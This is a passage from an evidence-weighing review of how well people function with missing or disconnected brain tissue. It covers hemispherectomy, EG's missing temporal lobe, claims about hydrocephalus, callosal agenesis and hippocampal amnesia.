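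Kliemann and colleagues also scanned the four adults while they watched *Partly Cloudy*, a short animated film without dialogue. In healthy viewers, one brain network responds when characters think or feel, and another responds when characters are in pain. Both networks normally extend across the two hemispheres. Each adult's surviving hemisphere contained both networks, and activity was more closely synchronized within each network than between them. In 2019, the same group had scanned adults with one hemisphere while they rested and found the usual large networks in roughly the usual places.

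These adults are not typical of people who have had the operation. The study required normal intelligence and the ability to lie still in a scanner, which excludes many patients. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* enrolled 34 people after hemispherotomy, and nine of them could not complete the imaging. Still, three exceptions refute the claim that nobody can understand emotions without a right hemisphere.

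Kliemann and colleagues point out that operations removing far less tissue than a hemispherectomy can cause more striking social impairments. One likely reason is that most brain structures come in pairs. A hemispherectomy removes one of each pair and leaves the other working, whereas a small injury near the midline can damage both and leave nothing suited to take over.

### EG, who has no left temporal lobe

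EG was 25 and in graduate school when a scan in 1987 showed that most of her left temporal lobe was missing. In most adults this lobe is essential for understanding language. EG had noticed no problem with language except that she was a terrible speller. She later completed an advanced professional degree, and she learned Russian well enough to dream in it. Some doctors told her that she should not have had more than a fifth-grade vocabulary, and she recalls that they seemed disappointed, even angry, that she did.

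Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas*, measured EG's verbal score at 130, which is at the 98th percentile. That score combines vocabulary with general knowledge and verbal riddles. The common claim that her vocabulary alone is in the 98th percentile comes from EG's own description. She was at the 79th percentile for nonverbal reasoning and the 93rd overall. She also answered 99 percent of the items on a grammar test correctly, and on an aphasia test she scored well above the cutoff below which aphasia is diagnosed.

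To find out where EG processes language, the researchers scanned her while she read sentences and strings of invented words such as "tuping" and "pome." Both tasks involve seeing letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar, so a region that responds more strongly to sentences probably helps in understanding them. The researchers located such regions in one half of the data and measured their responses in the other half, so that they would not mistake chance fluctuations for real responses. They compared EG with about 145 other people and repeated the procedure three years later.

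EG's language network had developed in the frontal and temporal lobes of her right hemisphere. The frontal areas responded about as strongly as other people's left frontal areas do, and the temporal areas responded more strongly.

EG's left frontal lobe is intact and responded normally when she did hard sums, but it did not respond to language in either session. Most people's frontal lobes respond to language on both sides, though less strongly on one. Tuckute and colleagues conclude that frontal language areas develop only if temporal areas on the same side set them up. EG's left frontal lobe apparently lacked the connections it needed to process language. But this evidence comes from one person, and a few people in the comparison group also had no frontal response to language in their less responsive hemisphere.

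Most readers have a small brain region that specializes in recognizing written words, and the researchers studying EG expected to find hers in the right temporal lobe. But according to Science News' *Elyse G.'s brain is fabulous. It's also missing a big chunk* (2023), she has no such region and seems to recognize words with a network spread across her visual cortex. EG therefore shows both kinds of compensation, since her language network moved to the mirror-image location and her reading relies on a different arrangement that produces the same result.

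EG's younger sister Martha lacks most of her right temporal lobe and also scores at or above average on tests of language and thinking. When the two sisters listened to sounds in the scanner, each one's remaining auditory cortex responded as it does in people who have auditory cortex on both sides. It was not enlarged or more active, which suggests that the two sides normally perform many of the same functions.

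A more extreme case is C1, a girl born without a left hemisphere because an artery was blocked before birth. In *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs*, Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026) report that at 14 she had weakness on her right side but no impairment of language or thinking. Unlike most people who have had a hemispherectomy, she had not had years of seizures from a diseased hemisphere. Her cortex processes language entirely on the right side.

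Wang and colleagues also examined the cerebellum in both cases. Each half of it connects mainly with the opposite half of the cortex, so most people's cerebellar responses to language are stronger on the right. EG's were stronger on the left, as expected. But a spot in her right cerebellum also responded selectively to language, although her left cortex has no language areas to drive it. C1's right cerebellum responded to stories even though C1 has no left cortex. The right cortex may send some fibers to the right cerebellum, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the cerebellum partly organizes itself, perhaps using sound signals arriving through the brainstem.

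### The Interesting Brains Project

EG wrote to MIT in 2016, after reading an article about research on music and the brain, and offered herself as a subject. The resulting study grew into the Interesting Brains Project, led by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko. Her team scans people whose brain tissue is missing or displaced. One of the project's questions, according to MIT's *About the Interesting Brains Project*, is why some of these people have lasting difficulties while others notice nothing. Many people volunteered after *Wired* published an article about EG in 2022. The team had scanned 30 people by the end of May 2023, and Science News reported that everyone tested so far had scored at or above average on language and cognitive tasks.

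That record partly reflects who volunteers. People who read about EG in a magazine and recognize themselves are unlikely to have severe disabilities. Outcomes also vary for reasons nobody can yet explain. Helen Carlson, who studies children with early strokes at the University of Calgary, told Science News that some with large injuries have only slight weakness on one side, while others with barely visible damage have profound, lifelong disabilities.

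*Functional specificity is a core principle of human brain organization* (Kean, Wolna and colleagues, 2024) reports the project's largest comparison, of 21 people with brain cysts. The cysts weighed from 5 to 258 grams, the largest about as much as a large grapefruit. The study examined what happens when the brain has less space, including whether neighboring areas merge so that the same patch of cortex handles, say, both language and general problem solving. It focused on parts of the brain where specialized areas lie close together, since any merging should show up there first.

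Areas that process faces, bodies, scenes, language and other people's thoughts were as distinct as in 30 people with typical brains. Kean and colleagues conclude that specialization is a hard constraint on how a human brain can be organized. Their data support this only for moderate losses, because none of the 21 people had lost more than 7 percent of their brain tissue. In February, Kean's CV (2026) still listed the full paper as forthcoming, and the study of EG's and C1's cerebellums followed in September.

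Cysts took up as much as 21 percent of brain volume, three times the greatest reduction in tissue. Much of the tissue that seemed to be missing from a scan had only moved. This distinction between displaced and lost tissue also matters for hydrocephalus.

### The student with "virtually no brain"

In hydrocephalus, too much fluid collects in the brain's chambers, called ventricles, and they swell. Untreated, the condition can kill or disable. In 1980 the journalist Roger Lewin wrote about the British neurologist John Lorber in a *Science* article titled "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?" Lorber said he had scanned a university student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics who had "virtually no brain," only a layer about a millimeter thick around the fluid. He also said that half of the patients whose ventricles filled more than 95 percent of the skull had IQs above 100.

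Several writers have built on the story. The science fiction author Peter Watts suggested that damage might push the surviving tissue to form unusually efficient connections, so that a fragment could do the work of a whole brain. Donald Forsdyke went further, discussing the possibility that memories are stored in some subatomic form, or even outside the body. He regarded two later reports as independent confirmation of Lorber's claims.

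Neither report confirms much. One was a 2012 paper by Oliveira and colleagues, the source of the scans Watts used to illustrate the story. The scans do not show Lorber's student. According to Branwen, Oliveira and colleagues had copied them from elsewhere and misstated their origin, and the paper has since been retracted. The other was a short report by Feuillet and colleagues (2007) about a French civil servant whose ventricles were enormously enlarged. His IQ was 75, 51 points below the student's. His case shows that a person with such a brain can hold a job, but his score doesn't support the idea that intelligence is unaffected.

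The evidence about the student is anecdotal. Branwen notes that Lorber never said which IQ test the student took or when, and that neither he nor his associates seem to have published the data in the decades since. Lewin included brain scans in his article but didn't say they were the student's. Nobody can check whether the layer of tissue was as thin as Lorber said.

The anthropologist John Hawks, whose 2007 critique Branwen quotes at length, doubts Lorber's measurements because CT scanners of the 1970s were too crude to measure a millimeter of tissue reliably. Even a healthy cortex is only about two millimeters thick. Hawks also finds the statistics implausible. Half of all healthy people have IQs above 100 by definition, so Lorber's figure would mean that his most extreme patients, many of whom were severely disabled, did as well as everyone else. Lorber was also looking for surprising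 cases, and may have found people whose intelligence would have been exceptional without the disease. Finally, Hawks does not believe that a doctor would send a healthy student for a brain scan, which was then rare and expensive, merely because his head seemed a little large.

The most useful of these criticisms is that a cortex can become thin without losing much tissue. Thinking depends on neurons and the connections between them, and a scan shows only volume. When fluid builds up slowly, the cortex can stretch around the growing cavity, and pressure may also pack its cells more closely together. Hawks thinks the reported patients lost little gray matter, which contains the cell bodies of the neurons, but may have lost a good deal of white matter, the fibers that connect them. This is plausible but not established, because few such patients have had detailed scans or autopsies. If he is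 right, Lorber's student had a compressed cortex and belongs in a different category from EG, whose tissue is missing.

Branwen also argues from evolution. Because brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, a species that could think equally well with a twentieth of it would have a large advantage. If hydrocephalus increased intelligence, one would also expect people with it to be common among eminent scientists. These arguments count against the idea that 95 percent of a brain is spare. They are weaker against the claim that a person in a modern society, with medical care and no predators, can get by with considerably less brain tissue than usual.

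Animal evidence has the same problem. In 2019, Ferris and colleagues described a laboratory rat, R222, that had severe hydrocephalus but normal weight, movement and spatial memory. The rat had spent two years in a cage with unlimited food and nothing to fear, so it may never have needed the abilities it had lost.

Lorber's defenders have a stronger case when they make a more modest claim. Branwen accepts Lorber's original medical point, that hydrocephalus is more treatable and the brain more robust than most doctors then believed. Lorber's patients may well have included people of normal intelligence whose scans looked catastrophic, but that would be little evidence of how much cortex a person can do without.

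### How much cortex can go

Hemispherectomy cases and C1 give the strongest evidence that a person can lose one entire hemisphere, about half of the cortex, and still have an IQ in the average range. Branwen writes that hemispherectomy has produced only deficits and no above-average intelligence, which is a little too harsh given the man with an IQ of 105. But none of these people has scored anywhere near 126, whereas EG, who is missing most of one lobe, has scored at or near it. No well-documented person has kept normal intelligence after losing much more than half of the cortex, and children born with almost none of it remain profoundly disabled.

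The timing of the loss affects language most. If the left hemisphere is lost before birth or in early childhood, the right can take over language. In an adult, the same loss usually causes severe and lasting aphasia. An older patient who loses the right hemisphere has less to relearn because language is normally on the left, which may be another reason the man who had surgery at 20 did so well.

Movement recovers least after a hemispherectomy. Everyone who has had one has some paralysis on the opposite side of the body, and Hawks infers that the regions for movement and sensation cannot relocate the way language can. He points out that this weakness would have been a far greater handicap for most of human history than it is now.

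Spatial ability may also suffer. The three adults without a right hemisphere in Kliemann and colleagues' study scored 15 to 19 points lower on perceptual tests than on verbal ones, presumably because the right hemisphere normally does much of the spatial processing. People who lose the left hemisphere can have a similar weakness, possibly because language moves to the right hemisphere and takes up cortex that would otherwise have served spatial skills. Researchers call this the crowding effect. EG's scores fit this pattern, at the 98th percentile for verbal ability and the 79th for nonverbal, but many people with ordinary brains have gaps as large. The woman in Kliemann's study who had lost her left hemisphere scored 101 on verbal tests and 95 on perceptual ones, so any crowding was slight.

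In EG and C1, as in the stroke patients whom Martin and colleagues scanned, the right hemisphere had taken over language. Science News reports that Elissa Newport of Georgetown University found the same shift in nearly all of 15 children and young adults with early strokes. All of these people still needed cortex for language, but other cortex could replace the usual areas.

However, brain tissue can take over the work of other tissue only within limits. Newport argues that the brain tends to respond to damage in a few set ways, and she rejects the popular idea that it is endlessly plastic. EG's left frontal lobe was healthy and close to the missing areas, yet it had no detectable role in language. Both findings fit Makin and Krakauer's view that a region's ability to take over a function depends on the capacity it already has. They also fit Byrnes's account, if EG's left frontal lobe lacked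 suitable connections.

Branwen compares this resilience to that of artificial neural networks, which can tolerate some damage because engineers commonly build them with more capacity than a task requires. Spare capacity may also explain why a brain with half its cortex can still learn so much. Losing that capacity may still make it harder to learn quickly and cope with unfamiliar demands, and a standard IQ test measures little of either ability.

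## No corpus callosum: normal IQ and social difficulty

People born without a corpus callosum have two working hemispheres but lack the main connection between them. The corpus callosum normally contains over 200 million nerve fibers, which carry signals about sensation, movement and thought between the hemispheres. It fails to form, completely or in part, in about 1 in 4,000 births, according to *Mental State Understanding in Children with Agenesis of the Corpus Callosum* (Lábadi and Beke, 2017).

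Many people born without a corpus callosum have other abnormalities, such as malformed cortex or a genetic syndrome. Children with Aicardi syndrome, for example, have severe intellectual disability, but the missing callosum is only one of several possible reasons. People with isolated agenesis are more informative because doctors find no other major malformation and no known syndrome. Even in these people, whatever stopped the callosum from forming may have altered the brain in ways too subtle for a scan to show.

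### Why agenesis differs from a split brain

Surgeons sometimes cut the callosum of a person with epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga had such patients look at a dot while pictures appeared to one side of it. A picture on the right reached the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people, and the patients named it easily. They could not name a picture on the left, because it reached only the right hemisphere. *Isolated agenesis of the corpus callosum and normal general intelligence development* (Guadarrama-Ortiz, Choreño-Parra and de la Rosa-Arredondo, 2020) also lists alien hand syndrome, in which a hand seems to act on its own, among the effects of damage to the front of the callosum after birth.

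People born without a callosum generally don't have these problems. Scientific American's *The Mystery of the Missed Connection* describes a 1991 experiment in which the neuropsychologist Maryse Lassonde and her colleagues asked blindfolded people to name objects by touch. Patients who had the operation as adults could not name what they held in the left hand, because touch signals from that hand go to the right hemisphere. Patients who had the operation in childhood and people born without a callosum could. A developing brain can apparently form another route for sending the information between hemispheres.

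Signals may still cross between the hemispheres through the anterior commissure, a bundle of fibers normally about a tenth the size of the callosum. Claudia Wolf, who wrote the Scientific American article, and her colleagues found it unusually large in four of the five people they studied. The fibers that should have formed the callosum often survive as well. They turn at the midline and run from front to back within their own hemisphere, in bundles called Probst bundles. These may conduct signals much as normal fibers do, but because they never cross to the other hemisphere, they cannot replace the callosum on their own.

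Signals may also pass through the thalamus, a relay near the center of the brain. In 2011, J. Mike Tyszka and his colleagues at Caltech scanned eight people who had no callosum and normal IQs. At rest, activity in their two hemispheres rose and fell together, much as it does in other people, though Tyszka had expected the hemispheres to work independently. Songbirds have no callosum either, and their hemispheres are also synchronized. Their hemispheres exchange information through the thalamus, so the team suspects that people may have a similar route.

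These detours have limits. Paul, Corsello and colleagues (2014), in *Agenesis of the corpus callosum and autism*, cite recordings in which visual signals stopped at the midline, as they do after surgery to cut the corpus callosum. Yet people with agenesis can compare letters or colors shown on opposite sides of their visual field, so simple information must cross even if the original signal does not. They do worse on tasks that are complex, fast and unfamiliar, as group conversations often are.

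### Intelligence in isolated agenesis

Ultrasound can reveal a missing callosum before birth, so researchers can follow children who were not selected for having symptoms. *Corpus Callosum Agenesis*, a 2020 review, cites a meta-analysis of 27 studies in which 76 percent of children with a prenatal diagnosis of isolated, complete agenesis developed normally. Other cases are found by accident. *Isolated Agenesis of the Corpus Callosum in a Four-Year-Old* (Almohammal, Alqarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a boy who had a brain scan because of headaches after a minor fall. He had no callosum, and his IQ was in the normal range.

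A child who is developing normally at four may still not have normal ability at twenty. Guadarrama-Ortiz and colleagues, who report a similar case of an eight-year-old, warn that subtle problems may appear as the demands on a child increase. *On the outside looking in* (Maxfield, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 47 articles, which concluded that people with complete or partial agenesis typically score below the general population. That review is less reassuring than the prenatal studies, perhaps partly because published cases overrepresent people with symptoms.

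Paul and colleagues tested 26 adolescents and adults, whose IQs averaged 95 and reached as high as 129. The study excluded anyone with an IQ below 70, so we can't infer a typical IQ from this average, but the highest score shows that some people reason very well without a corpus callosum. Sarah Mellnik, whom Scientific American profiled when she was 29, had struggled with schoolwork but was attending college part-time and had just made the dean's list.

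### What stays difficult when IQ is normal

Lynn Paul of Caltech and Warren Brown of Fuller Seminary have studied agenesis together for more than two decades. Their 2019 paper, *The Neuropsychological Syndrome of Agenesis of the Corpus Callosum*, identifies three core problems: reduced transfer of sensory and motor information between the hemispheres, slow thinking, and difficulty with complex reasoning and new kinds of problems. A person with a normal IQ can have all three, since they may solve familiar problems well but struggle to work out an unfamiliar one quickly.

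People with agenesis of the corpus callosum also have trouble with nonliteral language. Rehmel, Brown and Paul (2016), in *Proverb comprehension in individuals with agenesis of the corpus callosum*, found that 19 adults with agenesis and normal-range intelligence had more trouble understanding proverbs than 33 people of similar age, sex and intelligence. People with agenesis have the same trouble with sarcasm and many jokes, which require the listener to infer the intended meaning from the context, the speaker's tone or both.

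In *Social cognition in individuals with agenesis of the corpus callosum* (2010), Symington, Paul, Brown and their colleagues compared 11 adults with no corpus callosum to 13 others of similar age and IQ. The groups did equally well on two standard tests, one about characters' thoughts and one about tactless remarks. But when they watched videotaped social scenes, the adults with agenesis were worse at recognizing emotions and understanding some kinds of sarcasm. They evidently knew a good deal about how minds work but had trouble using that knowledge when they had to follow words, voices and faces at once. They had more difficulty with verbal cues than with visual ones, so slow visual processing was probably not the main obstacle.

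Children with agenesis have trouble with simpler tests. Lábadi and Beke studied 18 children aged about 6 to 8 with isolated agenesis, 16 with no callosum and two with part of one. They compared each child with another of the same sex and similar age and education, and the two groups had similar IQs. In one test, a child discovered that a candy tube held pencils and then had to say what their mother, who hadn't looked inside, would expect to find. Most four-year-olds get this right. In a harder test, a doll named Sally secretly watched another doll, Anne, move a marble, and the child had to say where Anne thought Sally would look for it. The children also chose between two words to describe the expression in each of 20 photographs, so guessing would give a score of about 10.

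| Measure | No callosum or part of one | Comparison children |
|---|---|---|
| Average IQ | 98 | 101 |
| Passed the candy-tube test | 8 of 17 | 16 of 18 |
| Passed the Sally and Anne test | 4 of 17 | 10 of 18 |
| Expressions identified, out of 20 | 12.8 | 15.6 |
| Parents' rating of prosocial behavior, out of 10 | 5.5 | 8.7 |

Lower general intelligence cannot explain these gaps, and the children's working memory was normal. They were worse than the others at suppressing an automatic response, as when they had to say "night" to a picture of the sun. But children who did badly on that task were not reliably worse at inferring beliefs. Lábadi and Beke suggest that the children may have had trouble with the language of the tests or with combining several pieces of information.

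Children with agenesis may acquire the basic understanding late, since the adults passed their story tests. But a delay is only one possible explanation, because the children and adults were different people taking different tests.

Some people with agenesis behave in ways that resemble autism. Paul and colleagues compared their 26 participants with 28 autistic adults whose brain scans showed no malformation. During a structured observation, 8 of the 26 met the criteria for autism. A full diagnosis also requires evidence of symptoms in early childhood, and only 3 of the 22 people whose parents supplied this information qualified. For the others, social problems may have become serious only later, when friendships depended more on fast conversation and unstated meanings.

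### Wanting company

People with agenesis may want less company, or they may just find it harder to handle. Parents often describe young children with the condition as sociable. In a handout based on research and parents' anecdotes, Doherty (2003) lists their strengths as enjoying physical contact and being with others, a happy mood, and an easygoing personality.

Maxfield and colleagues cite a survey of parents that covered 678 people with agenesis. Parents called their children happy but reported that only 22 percent enjoyed interacting with others their own age. Both could be true if the children like being with adults, who tend to slow down and forgive mistakes, but find their peers confusing. Some people in the survey also had cerebral palsy or seizures, which can limit a child's social life in other ways.

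Maxfield and colleagues interviewed eight Australians aged 23 to 72 with a missing or malformed corpus callosum. Six described misunderstanding social cues and failing to keep up with their peers, and more than half said they constantly felt alone. One woman was never invited to birthday parties and felt that she was "on the outside looking in." Lonely people want more company than they have, so the interviews suggest that these adults lacked social success more than social interest.

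One participant, Shannon, remembered choosing to play alone at school. Shannon may not have wanted company, or may have wanted a rest from trying to follow what other children said and did. Another participant, David, had a long career in a senior position and thought the condition had made little difference to him. The researchers recruited partly through support groups, which people who are doing well have less reason to join.

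Their questionnaire answers also show little sign of indifference to other people. Of the 26 people Paul and colleagues studied, 17 scored above a clinical cutoff for social anxiety, and someone who didn't care about other people's approval would have less reason for such anxiety. The 26 reported avoiding social situations less than the autistic group did, though the difference was statistically reliable only for those who did not meet the autism criteria. The study had no comparison group of people with neither condition, so it can't show whether their wish for company was as strong as average.

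### Caring about others

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (working out what another person feels) from affective empathy (feeling something in response). If agenesis impairs only social skill, it should reduce cognitive empathy but not affective empathy. *The aesthetics of empathy in agenesis of the corpus callosum*, a conference abstract, reports that adults with agenesis responded emotionally to photographs of people about as much as a comparison group did, but were worse at labeling the emotions. The difference in labeling was statistically reliable overall, but a follow-up analysis found it only for photographs composed in one particular way.

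One man's scores show a much larger gap. *Self-referential and social cognition in a case of autism* (Lombardo, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2012) describes AG, a 29-year-old with a small remnant of a corpus callosum, a diagnosis of Asperger syndrome and an IQ of 85. He scored 18 on a questionnaire about concern for other people, close to the average of 18.9 for people without autism. He scored only 6 on taking other people's perspectives, compared with averages of 18.5 for people without autism and 14.3 for the autistic comparison group.

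However, AG was describing himself, and he also reported great difficulty identifying his own feelings, a common problem in agenesis. *Alexithymia and somatization in agenesis of the corpus callosum* reports that 16 adults with agenesis had more trouble identifying and describing their feelings than 15 people of similar age and intelligence. This difficulty makes any questionnaire about their feelings harder to trust.

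Relatives often notice social problems that people with agenesis do not notice in themselves. In the study by Paul and colleagues, relatives of 15 out of 24 people with agenesis reported significant social difficulties, but only 7 out of 25 people reported them in themselves. The eight who met the autism criteria during observation rated their own empathy about as highly as the general population does, and only one reported significant social difficulty. Their empathy ratings may reflect the same lack of insight.

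The strongest evidence against intact concern is that parents in Lábadi and Beke's study rated children with agenesis much lower on prosocial behavior. The questionnaire covers whether a child is considerate, shares and helps, so it measures behavior rather than motives. A boy who doesn't notice that his sister is upset won't comfort her, however much he loves her. Children with agenesis who were better at inferring beliefs tended to have higher prosocial ratings, as one would expect if difficulty inferring beliefs limited their prosocial behavior, but the association fell just short of statistical significance.

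Byrnes's account allows for the same explanation, because a missing callosum should leave innate drives intact but could delay or weaken the cortical signals that trigger them. The parents' ratings are not enough to tell whether the signals are delayed or weakened or the drive itself is weaker. Researchers could test this by telling children plainly that someone is upset and watching whether they try to help.

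## Hippocampal damage: learning facts without remembering events

A person with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain can forget lunch within half an hour of eating it and still score above average on an IQ test. The damage severely impairs episodic memory, the memory of particular events, such as a trip to Paris. Researchers disagree about how much it impairs semantic memory, or general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

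### Fast and slow learning

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published an influential theory that divides learning between two systems. The hippocampus stores an event after a single experience by linking its parts, such as the people, the place and the order of what happened. The cortex changes its connections only slightly with each experience, so it gradually learns what many experiences have in common. Slow learning protects old knowledge, which a network would overwrite if it changed a great deal after every event. The hippocampus can also replay an event many times, which gives the cortex the repetition it needs.

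If this is right, someone without a hippocampus should be unable to remember single events but still learn slowly from repeated experience. It was unclear how much a person could learn this way. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, explain that in many theories, knowledge of facts begins as memories of events and is only later stored in the cortex. If those theories are right, a child with hippocampal damage should struggle even to learn language.

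### H.M.

H.M. (Henry Molaison) was 27 when the surgeon William Scoville operated on him in 1953 to control severe epilepsy. Scoville thought he had removed tissue up to 8 centimeters back from the tips of both temporal lobes. MRI scans four decades later showed that he had removed less: roughly the front 2 centimeters of each hippocampus, most of both amygdalae, and all of the entorhinal cortex, which links the hippocampus to the rest of the cortex, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*.

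*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that H.M.'s IQ rose from 104 shortly before the operation to 112 about 20 months after it, possibly because he was less drowsy. His memory quotient, a score that also averages 100, was only 67. He could not say where to find a lawn mower he had used the day before, and he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting better at them. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies.

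Scoville performed a similar operation on D.C., a doctor with schizophrenia, whose IQ afterwards was 122. D.C. had been in one hospital for six weeks but believed he had arrived the night before. Half an hour after drawing a dog and an elephant, he did not recognize the drawings as his own. Another patient, who lost only tissue in and around the amygdala on both sides, had a memory quotient of 125, so the loss of H.M.'s amygdalae probably did not cause his amnesia.

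H.M. could still learn some things. Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over three days. In a later experiment, he kept this skill for almost a year. He also learned the layout of a bungalow he moved into five years after the operation, and he could draw its floor plan three years after moving out. He had walked through those rooms thousands of times, and the cortex should be able to learn from that kind of repetition.

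H.M. had much more trouble learning facts. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which he studied eight rare words, such as "quotidian." Healthy people learned them in about seven rounds. H.M. had not learned any after 20, and the experimenters estimated that he would need 335. Later tests showed that he had learned a little about people who became famous after 1953, but he might recognize a name as famous without knowing the person's sex.

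Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues (2014), in *Postmortem Examination*, found a significant amount of hippocampal tissue in H.M.'s brain, so his case cannot show what a person can learn without a hippocampus. They also found a small lesion in his left frontal lobe and widespread damage to the white matter. He had lost cortex that other amnesic patients keep, which may be why his memory was worse than theirs.

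### His hunger, pain and concern for others

H.M. rarely mentioned being hungry, thirsty or in pain. Hebben, Corkin and colleagues (1985) tested how he perceived painful heat and asked him to rate his hunger and thirst before and after meals (*Diminished ability to interpret and report internal states*). He was poor at identifying pain, and his ratings did not change after he ate. They also tested five other people with severe amnesia and concluded that memory loss could not explain H.M.'s results, which they attributed to the removal of his amygdalae.

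That explanation is plausible, but the operation also removed other tissue, and people who have lost only the amygdala are a better test of it. The results also depend on what H.M. could report, and his hypothalamus may have detected that he needed food without this information reaching the circuits he used to describe how he felt.

His interest in other people seems to have survived. His family noticed no change in his personality, and Scoville and Milner found his motivation excellent during testing. Decades later, he told a researcher he was glad that what Scoville had learned from him had helped others. He also said he could not become a neurosurgeon, as he had once dreamed, because blood might spurt onto his glasses and cause him to injure the patient. These are anecdotes about a man who had formed his values before the operation, but none suggests that he had stopped caring about others.

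### Growing up with damaged hippocampi

H.M. had 27 years to acquire language and general knowledge. *Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory* (Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues, 1997) described three young people who had far less time. Beth was injured at birth, Jon by age 4 and Kate at 9. Later papers trace Jon's injury to breathing problems after his very premature birth. All three had hippocampi between 43 and 61 percent of the normal volume.

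In one test, the three patients had to learn where each of 20 objects belonged on a screen. Healthy people learned all or nearly all of the locations in fewer than two rounds, on average. None of the patients did so in ten rounds, and their choices were barely better than guesses. Their parents said they forgot most kinds of everyday things more than once a week, and often daily. Yet all three attended mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. Beth's intellectual development was impaired, possibly because she had also lost a good deal of white matter.

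Researchers call this condition developmental amnesia and have since studied larger groups. The table lists the largest group in Elward and Vargha-Khadem's review alongside Scoville's two patients. The patients took different memory tests, so the important comparison is between IQ and memory score within each row.

| Patients | When the damage occurred | Hippocampal damage | IQ | Memory quotient |
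|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Age 27 | Front part removed on both sides | 112 | 67 |
| D.C. | Adulthood | Front part removed on both sides | 122 | 70 |
| 18 people with developmental amnesia | Usually around birth | 28 to 62 percent smaller than normal | 95 (average) | 61 (average) |

Most children with developmental amnesia learn to walk and talk on schedule. Their families notice a problem when the children keep losing their belongings, get lost in new places and forget their own birthday parties. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that they depend heavily on relatives and teachers and can't become as independent as others their age. Jon has an IQ of 114, according to *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, and he stayed in an ordinary school until 18. At 28 he was a gardener's assistant, and *Impaired spatial and non-spatial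 configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that his memory made working difficult.

The size of the hippocampus affects memory more than it affects IQ. *Developmental amnesia and its relationship to degree of hippocampal atrophy* (Isaacs, Vargha-Khadem and colleagues) compared adolescents with developmental amnesia to others born prematurely. Hippocampi were on average 40 percent smaller than normal in the amnesic group and 8 to 9 percent smaller in the premature group. The two groups had similar IQs and did equally well on immediate memory tests, but the amnesic group did much worse after a delay.

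### How they acquire facts

Jon regularly takes the underground to the laboratory where researchers study him. One day the station elevator was broken and he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the elevator. Asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He had learned what usually happens on these trips but did not remember climbing the steps that day.

Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe an experiment in which Jon watched old newsreels. After a single viewing he recalled much less than two people of similar age and IQ, but after four viewings he recalled as much as they did when tested immediately. When he only had to choose the right answer from a list, he did about as well as they did, even after one viewing.

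In another experiment, Jon and a group of other people learned new facts. Jon recalled only half of them over six rounds, while the others needed three rounds to recall them reliably. But the others forgot more over the following weeks, and on a final test they recalled 20 percent of the facts from the first session, compared with Jon's 17 percent. Before the experiment, Jon's general knowledge was slightly better than that of eight university students.

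Pauly‐Takacs and Moulin (2025), in *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, tracked how long such knowledge lasts. They studied CJ, who developed amnesia after treatment for brain tumors at 11. At 15 he learned the meanings of 12 abbreviations, such as NCP for National Car Parks, a British company. He needed far more repetition than his 11-year-old sister, but after five years he remembered nine of the meanings and she remembered three. He rarely knew where he had learned them. For example, he said he had known NCP for nine years, from visits to the car park.

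One sibling is a poor comparison group, and CJ may have come across some of the abbreviations elsewhere. Tumors and radiotherapy had also damaged the rest of his brain. Even so, CJ, like Jon, learned slowly and kept much of what he learned.

### The dispute over the remaining tissue

Larry Squire and Stuart Zola argued that Beth, Jon and Kate may have had enough episodic memory left to build their knowledge slowly. Tulving and Markowitsch replied in *Episodic and Declarative Memory* (1998) that facts can enter semantic memory without passing through episodic memory. In their view, remembering experiences requires the hippocampus, but the cortex around it is enough for learning facts.

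All of these patients have some hippocampal tissue left, so none can settle whether people can learn facts without a hippocampus. Some of Jon's remaining tissue appears to work. In a scanner, his hippocampus was more active when he thought about the few events he remembered than about events he only knew had happened. This suggests that he relies on it less to retrieve facts than to remember events, but he may still have needed it to learn those facts. Duff and colleagues cite an estimate that a hippocampus that has shrunk by about 40 percent has lost nearly all its neurons, but that would make the activity in Jon's hard to explain.

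Duff and colleagues also think the field has confused two questions, whether people with hippocampal damage can learn facts normally and whether they can learn any at all. Researchers first asked about normal learning, but after H.M. failed to learn a single new word, they began to treat any learning as evidence that the hippocampus was unnecessary. Nobody has reliably shown normal learning after severe damage. Patients learn more slowly, learn less or need a special kind of task. The damage may also impair stored knowledge. In one experiment, adults with hippocampal amnesia listed about half as many features of familiar things, such as a shirt, as other people did.

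These objections are good evidence that people need the hippocampus to learn facts quickly, but weaker evidence that they need it to become knowledgeable, since Jon knows as much as many university students. Childhood offers years of repetition and may also give the cortex time to adapt. A woman known as P.S., whose hippocampus was damaged when she was 40, kept her old vocabulary but was poor at learning new words and the names of newly famous people. However, few adults have damage confined to the hippocampus, so it is hard to compare them with people like Jon.

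Damage outside the hippocampus may also contribute to the amnesia. A lack of oxygen can also damage the thalamus and the mammillary bodies, which are connected to the hippocampus. Dzieciol, Bachevalier and colleagues (2017) examined these structures in *Hippocampal and diencephalic pathology in developmental amnesia*. *Diencephalic integrity explains aspects of hippocampal amnesia* (2026) attributes part of the memory loss in patients with hippocampal damage to this wider circuit.

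### Friends, family and the future

H.C., a woman with developmental amnesia whose hippocampi are about half the normal size, has a normal number of close relationships. *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory* reports that she was engaged to be married when researchers tested her at 23. Maintaining relationships is a usual sign of social motivation, so hers seems intact. She evidently did not need detailed memories of shared events to become attached to people.

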